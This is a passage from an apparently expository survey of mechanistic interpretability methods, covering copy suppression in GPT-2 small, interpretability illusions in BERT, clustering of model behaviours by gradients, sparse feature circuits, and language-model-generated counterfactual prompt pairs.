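They explain these cases as *copy suppression*. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

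To see why this helps, suppose (with made-up numbers) that the model would give "love" a probability of 40% and "war" 30% without the head, and that the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, "love" has about 20% and "war" about 40%. The loss on "war" falls from 1.20 to 0.91. If the text had continued with "love" instead, the loss would have risen from 0.92 to 1.62.

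To count how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues turned the explanation into three conditions:

1. One of the model's ten most confident predictions, at the point where the head reads the residual stream, is a token that has already appeared in the text. They found these predictions with the *logit lens*, which converts the stream into logits early, as if the remaining layers did not exist.
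2. That earlier token is one of the two that the head attends to most.
3. It is also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most.

In the sample from the top 5%, 80% of the cases met all three conditions. This gives little information about the other 95% of positions, where the head might do something else.

The head's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on any choice of text. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would output if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten it lowered most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". The researchers also calculated which token the head would attend to if the residual stream predicted a given word, and 95.7% of the time it was that same word.

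### Keeping only the proposed mechanism

McDougall and colleagues next tested the head on all of the text, not just the strongest cases. They removed everything from the head except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained. They call this *copy suppression-preserving ablation* (CSPA).

After "All's fair in love and", the head adds up vectors from "All", "'s", "fair", "in", "love" and "and". CSPA restricts this sum in two ways. First, it replaces the vectors with their averages, except those from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next. Here, only the vector from "love" remains. Second, CSPA keeps only the part of this vector that directly changes the logit of "love", and only if that part lowers the logit. The head can then lower the logit of "love" but has no other effect specific to this sentence.

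To score the result, they used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. If $\pi$ is the model's normal distribution over the next token and $\pi_{\text{Abl}}$ is its distribution after an ablation, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{Abl}}) = \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{Abl},i}}.$$

They averaged this over OpenWebText, once for CSPA and once for mean ablation (MA) of the head's direct contribution to the logits:

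$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}}$$

The score is 1 if CSPA leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it changes them as much as removing the head's whole direct contribution does. Head 10.7 scored 76.9%. The table also shows how the score depends on the measure and on what the ablation keeps.

| What remains of the head | Measure | Effect explained |
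|---|---|---|
| Vectors from strongly predicted tokens | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Lowering of attended tokens | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions (CSPA) | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions (CSPA) | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions (CSPA) | Absolute change in loss | 45% |

The last two rows differ because positions where CSPA makes the loss too high can cancel out positions where it makes it too low in the net figure, but not in the absolute one. By the absolute figure, the mechanism accounts for less than half of the head's effect on the loss at individual positions. McDougall and colleagues attribute this mainly to the many positions where the head isn't very useful.

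CSPA also recovered more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a score of 50% is clearly not a sign of copy suppression. None of them scored as high as head 10.7, but its 76.9% is convincing mostly because evidence from the weights also supports copy suppression.

Part of what CSPA misses seems to be a broader version of the same behaviour. In 42% of the pairs of positions examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". CSPA keeps only the effect on the attended token, so it discards the effect on related tokens.

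### Why the head looked like an error

On IOI, the right answer is always a name that has already appeared in the prompt. The Name Mover Heads start to copy it into the output, and head 10.7 suppresses it, as it would any copied word. Because the template contains only cases where the copied word is correct, the head always seems to hurt performance. In ordinary text, the copied word is often wrong, and suppressing it reduces the loss on average.

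McDougall and colleagues tested this link on IOI by replacing what the negative heads receive from the Name Mover Heads with values from other prompts. Before the replacement, the negative heads attended more to the right name than to the wrong one. Afterwards, this preference almost vanished. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) finds, on one IOI template, that removing the two negative heads can improve the task score, as this explanation predicts.

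Copy suppression also distorts measurements of other heads. If a researcher disables the Name Mover Heads, the negative heads have less to suppress, so the score falls by less than the Name Movers had contributed. This is a case of *self-repair*, where later parts of a model compensate for a disabled one. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in this experiment.

Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging may also be partly right. Removing head 10.7's direct contribution turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident overall. But McDougall and colleagues point out that the head's influence on confidence could be a side effect of suppressing copies, not the reason the head formed in training.

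A head that lowers logits can also help on IOI. In GPT-2 Medium, a larger model, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found a negative head that lowers the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Most of the heads it relies on are not the ones that copy names. In small transformers that sort lists, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a suppressing head that works in parallel with the copying head. The suppressing head never receives the copying head's output, so it can't be correcting a copy after the fact.

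### What the ranking leaves out

Sampling by increase in loss selects positions where the head helps. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes the prediction worse in OpenWebText almost as often as it makes it better. The sample excludes the harmful cases by design, so it would miss any passage that worked like an IOI prompt. The test with CSPA covers harmful cases too, because KL divergence counts any change in the predictions. But the mechanism fits the strongest cases best. In the 1% of positions where removing the head changed the output most, CSPA explained 88.1% of the effect, well above the overall figure.

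Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated component, can also hide cases that belong in the sample. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several models on the kind of text used in training, including a million tokens of the Pile for most of the Pythia models. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens where its output directly raised the logit of the correct next token the most. Later layers often made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes they overcompensated, improving the prediction. Ranking tokens by the effect of ablation would therefore place many of them low even though the head matters there. Ranking by the head's direct effect, as Rushing and Nanda did, avoids this problem but misses anything the head contributes through later layers.

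Copy suppression also describes what the head does but not exactly when it does it. CSPA keeps the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't explain how strongly the head attends to "love". McDougall and colleagues tried to calculate the attention using only how strongly the residual stream predicts each word in the text, which recovered 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting an adjustment for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%, but made the method much more complicated. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head was attending most to a capitalized word.

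Another drawback is that web passages don't come with counterfactual prompts, so McDougall and colleagues used averages for their tests on OpenWebText. They returned to IOI prompts to show that the Name Mover Heads drive the negative heads. Linzen and colleagues had similarly set aside their mined sentences when they looked inside their network. They built 80 sentences from two patterns, "The toy(s) of the boy(s)" and "The toy(s) that the boy(s)". The patterns differ by one word, which changes the noun that the next verb must agree with. Mined passages also differ in length, so averaging position by position requires aligning them.

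### One neuron, several meanings

The passages that activate a component most strongly can mislead researchers, even when the pattern in them seems obvious. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most strongly in each of four corpora.

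Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in every corpus, but a different one each time. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the corpora. They call this an *interpretability illusion*.

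Two people found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, so the patterns were not just the product of eager annotators. More worryingly, random directions in the activation space did as well as neurons, with patterns found in 82% of their sets. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to share a topic. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, and the furthest sentences in one corpus may be unrelated to those in another.

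Some directions keep their meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a given word becomes steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. This was true of 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs in any single corpus, but only 1.9% in all four corpora at once. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

One response is to use a mixed corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checked that the top examples for each neuron it studied came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. This is a fairly weak test, since two datasets can contain similar writing. The evidence for head 10.7 is stronger because it includes the weights, and because the head also suppresses repetition in sequences of random tokens, which don't resemble any corpus.

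Corpora can also disagree because of which examples are sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied automated interpretation, where one language model describes a feature from its top examples and another scores the description. They ranked features by one of these scores on the Pile and then on C4, both general collections of web text, and the two top-ten lists overlapped less than chance would predict. Overlap also tended to be below chance when they drew new examples from the same corpus, so much of the instability comes from sampling, not from features changing their meaning.

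### Later uses of the method

Later studies have used ordinary text to find out what else a known component does. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used lists of numbers, days, months and similar words to identify heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". They then ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random 512-token passages from the Pile to study its strongest successor head. They collected the positions where removing this head's direct contribution increased the loss, and those where it reduced the correct token's logit more than removing any other head's did.

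Moving along a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. The head also helped to complete acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", which the word lists could not have revealed. Another 28.7% of the reduction fitted none of the four categories that Gould and colleagues defined, which suggests that clustering passages without naming the behaviour first could help.

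Other work skips the ranking and compares kinds of token across all the text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) removed the information about position that a cluster of early heads adds to the residual stream. The loss rose by 0.028 on tokens inside numbers and 0.016 on tokens that start a word. It barely changed on punctuation and fell slightly on tokens that continue a word. The study infers that the cluster helps the model continue sequences, not assemble words from fragments. Comparing all the tokens avoids a bias towards extreme cases, but it can't show differences within a category.

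Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, returned to IOI templates to study when suppression develops during training. Early on, Pythia models prefer the repeated name because heads that copy it are already active, while the head that later suppresses it most does not yet suppress it much. In Pythia-160M, accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, below the 50% expected from guessing. The loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell throughout this period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so it did not reveal the errors on IOI.

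## Can a corpus reveal behaviours that nobody has named?

When Gould and colleagues studied a successor head on ordinary text, more than a quarter of its reduction in loss fitted none of the categories they had defined. Categories chosen in advance only cover behaviours that somebody has thought of. Researchers can instead have an algorithm group passages by what happens inside the model as it processes them, then look for what the passages in each group have in common.

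### Sorting tokens by their gradients

Later work mostly builds on a method from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why a language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, even though some abilities appear suddenly. They hypothesised that a model learns many separate skills, or *quanta*, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the $k$-th most common skill is needed on a share of tokens $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the loss of a model that has learned the first $n$ skills exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so many small jumps add up to a smooth curve.

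If this is right, a list of the quanta would also be a list of the model's behaviours. To look for quanta, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens from the Pile that Pythia-70M predicted with a loss below 0.1 (a probability above 90%). They left out tokens that the model could predict by induction, because these are very common and had been hard to cluster in early experiments.

For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers. If two predictions depend on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. With $\hat g_i$ as the gradient for token $i$, scaled to length 1, the similarity of two tokens is

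$$\hat{C}_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\hat g_i\cdot \hat g_j)}{\pi}$$

The similarity between two tokens is 1 if their gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. *Spectral clustering*, a standard method that groups items by their pairwise similarities, then divided the tokens into 400 groups.

Many of the groups, though not all, were coherent. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason. One group contained predictions of the next item in numbered sequences, so its answers were many different numbers. In a model trained on simple children's stories, one group contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of nouns that the story had already mentioned.

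The evidence that these groups are quanta is weaker. Based on how the Pythia models' loss falls with model size, cluster size should follow a power law in rank with an exponent of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But on an artificial task with 500 known skills, their method gave −1.1 when the exponent should have been −1.4. Since the method was off by 0.3 where the answer was known, coming within 0.16 of the predicted exponent on real text is weak support for the theory.

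The clustering also assumes that each token depends on one skill, which Michaud and colleagues call unlikely. When they followed individual tokens through models of increasing size, the loss on most of them fell at several sizes, as expected if several skills contribute. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the hypothesis typically treats skills as independent, leaving out how some build on others.

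### From a cluster to a circuit

The clusters can be useful even if the theory is wrong, but each is only a list of passages. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) followed the clustering with an automatic search for the circuit behind each cluster, and produced thousands of circuits for Pythia-70M.

These circuits consist of features instead of attention heads. To find the features, Marks and colleagues trained *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

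$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a feature, $f_i$ is how active it is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is what the dictionary misses, which is between 1% and 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept the errors in the circuits as separate nodes, so each circuit shows how much of the behaviour the features don't explain.

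The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on passages from the Pile and keep the positions where its loss on the next token is below 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the experiment. A loss of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of 74%. Drop a position if its last token and the answer have already appeared side by side in the passage.
2. Describe each remaining context by a vector taken from the model's internals, and cluster the vectors.
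3. For each context in a cluster, estimate how much the loss on the actual next token would rise if a given feature were set to zero.
4. Add up each feature's effects over all positions in the passage, average the totals over the cluster, and keep the features above a threshold. Then score the connections between features in a similar way.

The effect in step 3 is

$$\text{IE}(f; x) = m(x \mid f = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log P(y \mid x),$$

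where $y$ is the token that actually came next. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that the model gives "4" a probability of 92%, and that this would fall to 50% without the feature. The effect is then 0.69 − 0.08 = 0.61. Measuring this separately for tens of thousands of features would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated it from gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value.

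For templated sentences about subject–verb agreement, the same researchers averaged effects at each position. Positions in one passage of a cluster don't correspond to positions in another, so each feature appears only once in the circuit, with its effects summed over the whole passage. Positive and negative effects can cancel in this sum, as Haklay and colleagues found for edges.

### Two clusters with several mechanisms inside

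Cluster 475 looks like a single behaviour, predicting "to" before a verb. Its circuit starts with features for verbs that often take an infinitive, like "remember" and "require", and then divides into two paths. One path detects words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". The other detects the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". The paths don't fully merge, but both raise the probability of "to" in the last layer.

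A grammar book would also treat these as two constructions, so someone reading the passages carefully might have separated them. The other example, cluster 382, is harder to anticipate. It contains the next item in numbered sequences, and most people would describe the rule as "add one to the last number".

The circuit for this cluster contains general succession features, which work for many numbers and letters, but also narrow induction features, which respond only to particular tokens. For example, a text might have the headings "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3", followed by another "Chapter". Early features detect the "3", and later ones respond to "iii" and "Three" as well. At the final "Chapter", an induction feature detects that the same word came before a "3" and copies information from it. A succession feature turns this into "4", and the strongest feature in the last layer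 is specific to going from "3" to "4" in such lists.

Step 1 of the procedure was supposed to remove induction, and it does remove passages where copying gives the whole answer. It keeps this passage because "Chapter 4" has not appeared before, but copying still supplies half of the computation. A study that tested succession on bare word lists would miss the copying, since such lists have no repeated word like "Chapter".

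Averaging over the cluster hides which passages use which features. If a feature has an effect of 0.6 in half of the passages and none in the others, its average is 0.3. That is above the threshold for the "to" circuit (0.25) but below the one for the successor circuit (0.4). A feature that only matters for "3" needs a very large effect there for its average over all the numbers to pass the threshold. There may be no single passage that uses the whole circuit.

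The evidence for separate mechanisms comes from people inspecting the features and connections. A stronger test would be to split cluster 475 into its two constructions, disable one path, and check that the model's predictions get worse on only one kind of passage. Marks and colleagues call evaluating clusters and their circuits an important open problem.

### The cluster as the definition of the task

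In a templated study, a researcher chooses the task and then looks for the mechanism. Here the cluster defines the task, and it comes without a human-proposed algorithm. In IOI, one variable is which name repeats, and its value is known for every prompt. Nobody has specified the variables for cluster 475, so researchers can't run interchange interventions or calculate IIA. A researcher can propose an algorithm after reading the circuit, but it needs to be tested on passages other than the ones that suggested it.

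Agreement within a cluster also comes partly from the clustering method. If passages are grouped because the same features affect their predictions, finding that a few features matter across the cluster is not much of a discovery. The finding would be more convincing if those features also mattered in new passages that a person had judged to show the same behaviour.

The filter for confident predictions also narrows the range of behaviours. In the Pythia models, tokens with a loss near zero are by far the most common, but they contribute little to the average loss. The clusters therefore cover text that the model predicts well and leave out its mistakes and most of the text it predicts badly, so the passages are not a representative sample of the model's behaviour on real text.

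### Zero in place of a counterfactual

A web passage has no natural counterfactual, so Marks and colleagues compare each feature with zero. This can give credit to less specific features. For example, "They asked us" can be paired with the counterfactual "They saw us", which makes "to" much less likely. A feature that is equally active in both, perhaps one for plural pronouns, scores zero because its activation does not change. Compared with zero, the same feature counts whenever the prediction of "to" depends on it, even if it does not distinguish this context from others. The metric has a similar effect, because a logit difference compares two particular answers but −log P compares the answer with every other token, so features that merely favour common English words can score well.

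Zeroing part of a model may produce a state that never occurs on real text. This matters less for features than for attention heads, because most features are inactive most of the time. In the residual stream of Pythia-70M, about 54 to 108 of roughly 33,000 features per layer are active on an average token. But some features probably always occur together, so removing only one creates an unnatural combination. Zeroing the error terms is also unnatural, because they are almost never zero.

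The best evidence that these scores are useful comes from a named task. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses. They found its circuit by scoring features against a baseline of zero, and a person judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the profession, many of which responded to gendered names and pronouns. On a balanced set of biographies, disabling the 55 features raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered the classifier's agreement with gender from 87.4% to 54.0%. A discovered cluster has no balanced test set, so nobody can run the same check on it.

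Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured how quickly a model's predictions change when a component's weights move slightly. Unlike ablation, this measure needs no replacement value. They tested it on bracket matching in Pythia-1B by comparing how it changed during training with how the effect of removing each component changed. The correlation was 0.51, but much of it came from a trend shared by the whole model, so the measure can't yet replace ablation.

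### Which vectors to cluster, and how many groups

Marks and colleagues tried five ways of describing a context, each with its own idea of what makes two contexts alike.

| Input to the clustering | Two contexts are close if |
|---|---|
| Activations of components | the model's internal states are similar, whether or not they affect the answer |
| Activations of features | the same features are active |
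| Effects of components | the same components support the answer |
| Effects of features | the same features support the answer |
| Gradients of the weights | the same change to the weights would improve both predictions |

They clustered gradients from 100,000 contexts. A table of pairwise similarities would have had ten billion entries, so they compressed the gradients and used *k-means*, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres. For the other representations, they used spectral clustering on 8,192 contexts and chose the number of clusters that gave the most clusters with more than one context, which favours a fine division.

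In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) did not choose the number of groups in advance. They took 780,000 tokens from 13 parts of the Pile and estimated how each attention head in Pythia-14M would respond if the training data gave slightly more weight to that token in that context. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low *conductance*, the share of a group's links that lead out of it. A group with 100 links, 10 of which lead out, has a conductance of 0.1.

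This produced 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication were in a different cluster from asterisks used for text formatting, and different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign shared a cluster. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, labelled the clusters, and people checked the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that covered more than 90% of their tokens. About half of the 510 clusters matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M.

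The number of clusters depends on settings such as the conductance threshold, and it isn't a count of the model's behaviours. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the method found only 241 to 358 clusters, although larger models can surely do more. Gordon and colleagues suggest that this is because the estimates get noisier in larger models and responses to more patterns blur together. The tokens in the original 510 clusters stayed close together in the larger models, which is good evidence that those groups are not specific to one small network.

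Each token belongs to at most one of these clusters, so this approach still assumes one skill per token. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) relaxes that assumption by applying dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, to the gradients of whole training documents, so that a document can combine several components. The most coherent of the 500 components matched tasks such as arithmetic, trivia questions and refusing requests, although nobody had labelled the documents. Adding a component to the weights also changed the model's behaviour, which is better evidence than a plausible label. In one case, the use of bulleted lists rose from 33% to 94%.

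*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits each token's loss into parts and clusters tokens by how these parts change during training. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The method needs saved copies of the model from throughout training, which few developers release. Rai and colleagues also cluster single prompts, by which of the model's edges matter for each one, but their prompts come from mixtures of tasks that already have names.

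Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers from the open model Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They clustered the answers both by meaning and by the features that supported them. Answers grouped together for their similar meanings could have quite different mechanisms, and vice versa. Reading a cluster's passages may therefore not show whether they share a mechanism, and reading was the only check on most of the clusters described here. Their method sets the number of groups by balancing a penalty for each extra group against the spread within groups, but the researcher still chooses how to weight the two.

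Parts of the pipeline have been scaled up further than the whole. Kharlapenko et al. (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning*, adapted the circuit search to Gemma-1 2B, which has 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, but used it on tasks they had chosen themselves. Ji and colleagues report that methods related to Gordon and colleagues' have been applied to models with 6.9 and 9 billion parameters.

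### Grouping and naming the features

A circuit with dozens or hundreds of features also needs simplifying before anyone can read it. Researchers usually do this by hand, sorting the features into *supernodes*, groups that seem to play the same role. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) automates the sorting by comparing the contexts in which features are active.

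They take the contexts where a feature is most active and weight each one by its share of the total activation. To compare two features, they find the cheapest way of moving weight between contexts so that one set of weights becomes the other:

$$\hat{D}(i,j) = \min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,C_{pq}$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from context $p$ to context $q$, and $C_{pq}$ is the distance between the model's internal states in those contexts, with all layers joined into one vector. Suppose feature A has weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on two contexts that are 4 units apart, and feature B has 0.5 on each. The optimal plan moves 0.25 over a distance of 4, so the features are 1 unit apart. Doubling all of A's activations wouldn't change this distance, which is useful because activations vary in size between layers.

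The method groups similar features into supernodes. It averages the distances between the features in each group, adds up these averages, and searches for the grouping with the lowest total.

On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method's groups were similar to those people had made by hand. Cao and colleagues also prove that if the groups are far enough apart compared with the error in the estimated distances, the method recovers the groups that the same distance would give with perfect data. The proof doesn't show that features in a group do the same job, because two features can be active in the same passages and push the prediction in opposite directions. *ADAG* (2026) instead groups features by what influences them and what they influence, and has a language model describe the groups. It uses 64 groups for a set of questions about capitals.

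The result also depends on who names the groups. When Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to describe individual features, the researchers often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instructs the language model that sorts the features never to form a group for a grammatical or structural pattern. Under that rule, the features that separate "excited to" from "asked us to" would be left ungrouped, and cluster 475 would look like a single behaviour again.

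## What changes when a language model writes the prompts?

When a language model writes the prompts, the researcher still decides what problem they pose, as with a template, but the model chooses the wording. The researcher describes a behaviour and asks for many sentences that pose the same problem in different words, each with a matching counterfactual. Passages from a corpus come without counterfactual prompts, and when an algorithm has grouped them, nobody has stated what problem they pose.

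In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had language models write large sets of test questions to measure how other models behave, for example how often they repeat a user's opinion back. Those questions only have to draw out an answer, but prompts for a circuit study have to meet stricter conditions, because the researcher moves activations from one prompt in a pair to the other and needs to know beforehand what effect that should have.

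### From a request to an accepted pair

The researcher first states the behaviour and its variables. In IOI, the variable is which of the two names is repeated, while the event, verb and sentence length can vary.

The request also has to specify what the counterfactual changes and what it keeps. For example, the request in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a study of whether models explain their own answers accurately, lists the concepts in a question, marks each one to keep or to change to a given value, and tells the model to make only those changes. It ends by asking whether the edited question is coherent, yes or no. For IOI, a researcher could ask for a sentence about two people with common first names that repeats the name of the one who acts and stops before the other name, then ask the model to rewrite it with the other person acting and nothing else changed.

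Suppose a model returns this (made-up) pair:

- "The argument between Alice and Tom ended when Tom apologised to" (answer: Alice)
- "The argument between Alice and Tom ended when Alice apologised to" (answer: Tom)

The pair then goes through five filters:

1. **Correct and unique answer.** The first sentence could also continue with "her" or "everyone", so the test is whether only one of the two names fits. It does in both sentences.
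2. **Minimal difference.** Only one word differs, and it changes only the variable.
3. **Equal length.** One single-token name replaces another, so the two prompts line up token by token.
4. **Duplicates.** No earlier pair uses this sentence. A sentence that differs only in its names should count as a duplicate, or the set will fill up with copies of a few frames.
5. **Solved by the studied model.** GPT-2 small has to score Alice above Tom on the first prompt and Tom above Alice on the second.

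Here is a pair that should fail:

- "Alice lent Tom her umbrella, and the next morning Tom returned it to" (answer: Alice)
- "Alice lent Tom her umbrella, and the next morning Alice returned it to" (answer: unclear)

The two prompts again differ by one word and have the same length. GPT-2 small might even predict Tom on the second prompt, since Alice's name is the one that repeats. But the umbrella belongs to Alice, so she can't return it to Tom, and the second prompt has no correct answer. The first prompt is flawed too, because a reader could work out the answer from who owns the umbrella without noticing which name repeats. If the model does the same, the experiment won't distinguish between these two ways of reaching the answer. Richer stories make prompts more varied but also add more clues of this kind.

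### Why counterfactuals are hard to generate

Language models often fail to write valid counterfactuals. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models each edited the facts in 150 medical questions to change the answer, and only 228 of the 900 edits (25%) were valid. Most failures either left the answer unchanged, like the umbrella pair, or changed more than necessary. In another 104 cases, the model restated the target answer without changing the facts.

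Edits written by a language model fail more often when the model is asked to keep them small. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to edit a description so that their own decision about it would flip. On a dataset about people's incomes, 97% of the edits worked when the models could change as much as they liked, but only 36% worked when they had to change as little as possible. Neither more capable models nor models that reasoned for longer were clearly better. This task is harder than writing an IOI pair, because the model has to predict its own behaviour and not just the correct answer. But the trade-off probably applies to both, since a larger edit is more likely to change the answer and also more likely to change something else.

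A high success rate doesn't guarantee clean pairs. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports normalised edit sizes from 14 to 61 among models whose edits worked 89% to 100% of the time on one dataset.

One remedy is to let the model revise its edits. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) returned them with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence and the words that had influenced it most. This gave a better balance between successful edits and small ones than three earlier methods did. In a circuit study, though, feedback from the studied model would bias the dataset towards words that this model happens to be sensitive to.

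Another remedy is to have a program make the edit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) builds its pairs this way and discards agreement pairs whose two prompts differ in length. It also regenerates the prompts for each model's tokenizer, since a name that is one token in one model may be two in another. For subject–verb agreement, it changes the number of the subject and of every word that agrees with it. It also changes the attractor, the distracting noun before the verb, so that it still differs in number from the subject and is just as misleading as before. A minimal pair in this sense changes one variable of the problem, even if that takes more than one word.

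Programs can also check answers. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) used made-up words in multi-step reasoning problems and a validator that worked out the correct and counterfactual answers from the finished text. All 1,000 problems passed. The validator can do this because each prompt states every relevant fact in a known form, which a freely written sentence doesn't. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) makes answers unique by adding the same list of options to both prompts, so "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of" each come with an instruction to choose from a list of countries. The drawback is that the model now chooses from a list instead of recalling the country.

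It seems sensible to have a language model write the sentences and a program swap the names and check the lengths. Someone still has to read the pairs for problems like the umbrella.

### What recent studies have generated

In the most detailed example, *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that produce emotional language. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20 neutral scenarios in each of eight everyday domains, with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome for each scenario, which gave 480 short texts. The three outcomes share the same people, time and setting. The instructions banned words like "happy" and "sad", so that any emotion would have to come from the events.

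The researchers then had Llama respond to each text six times, once with each of six emotions. To isolate the emotion, they subtracted the average activations of a text's six versions from the activations of each version, which removes what the versions have in common. They averaged the results for each emotion over all the texts to get a direction for that emotion. When they added these directions to the model's activations on new texts, without asking for any emotion, the responses expressed the intended emotion 91% of the time.

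Wang, Zhang and colleagues checked the responses fairly thoroughly. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each one expressed the right emotion, and people verified its judgements. Keeping only the successful responses removed just over 1% of them, so it can't have changed much. The test set is weaker. The researchers describe it as outside the original domain, but they generated it with the same procedure. The results on it show that the directions work on new texts of the same kind, but not that the mechanisms transfer to any natural language input, as the researchers claim.

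Other studies have generated prompts to find *persona vectors*, directions that correspond to character traits such as flattery. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the original method. For each trait, a strong model writes 40 questions, a scoring guide and five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The studied model answers the questions under each instruction, and a third model discards answers that don't follow the instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer.

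*Neural Transparency* (2025) followed this recipe with Claude Haiku 3.5 as the writer and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the studied model. It used a judge from a different company so that Claude would not grade answers to its own prompts. The risk-taking study simplified the recipe to five fixed pairs of instructions and 12 fixed questions for every trait, with no judge. It notes that fixing the prompts does not fix the data, because the vector also depends on the studied model's answers.

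*Query Circuits* (2025) has GPT-4o paraphrase a question nine times to help trace how a model answers that question. In *Mechanist* (2026), an AI system designs whole interpretability experiments. When the system studied how models represent beliefs, it still used templates for part of its dataset, putting the same statements into frames about "I", James and Mary. It kept the statements in the test set separate from the ones it had analysed.

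Most of these studies don't have to line up their prompts token by token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, for example, read the activations only at the last token, which every prompt has. Studying a circuit that connects particular words in the sentence also requires activations at those words, so their positions have to be matched across prompts.

### Lining up prompts of different lengths

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the fourth token is the first mention of the subject, John. In "The argument between Alice and Tom ended when Tom apologised to", the fourth token is the indirect object, Alice. Averaging an edge's score at the fourth token over both prompts therefore mixes two different roles.

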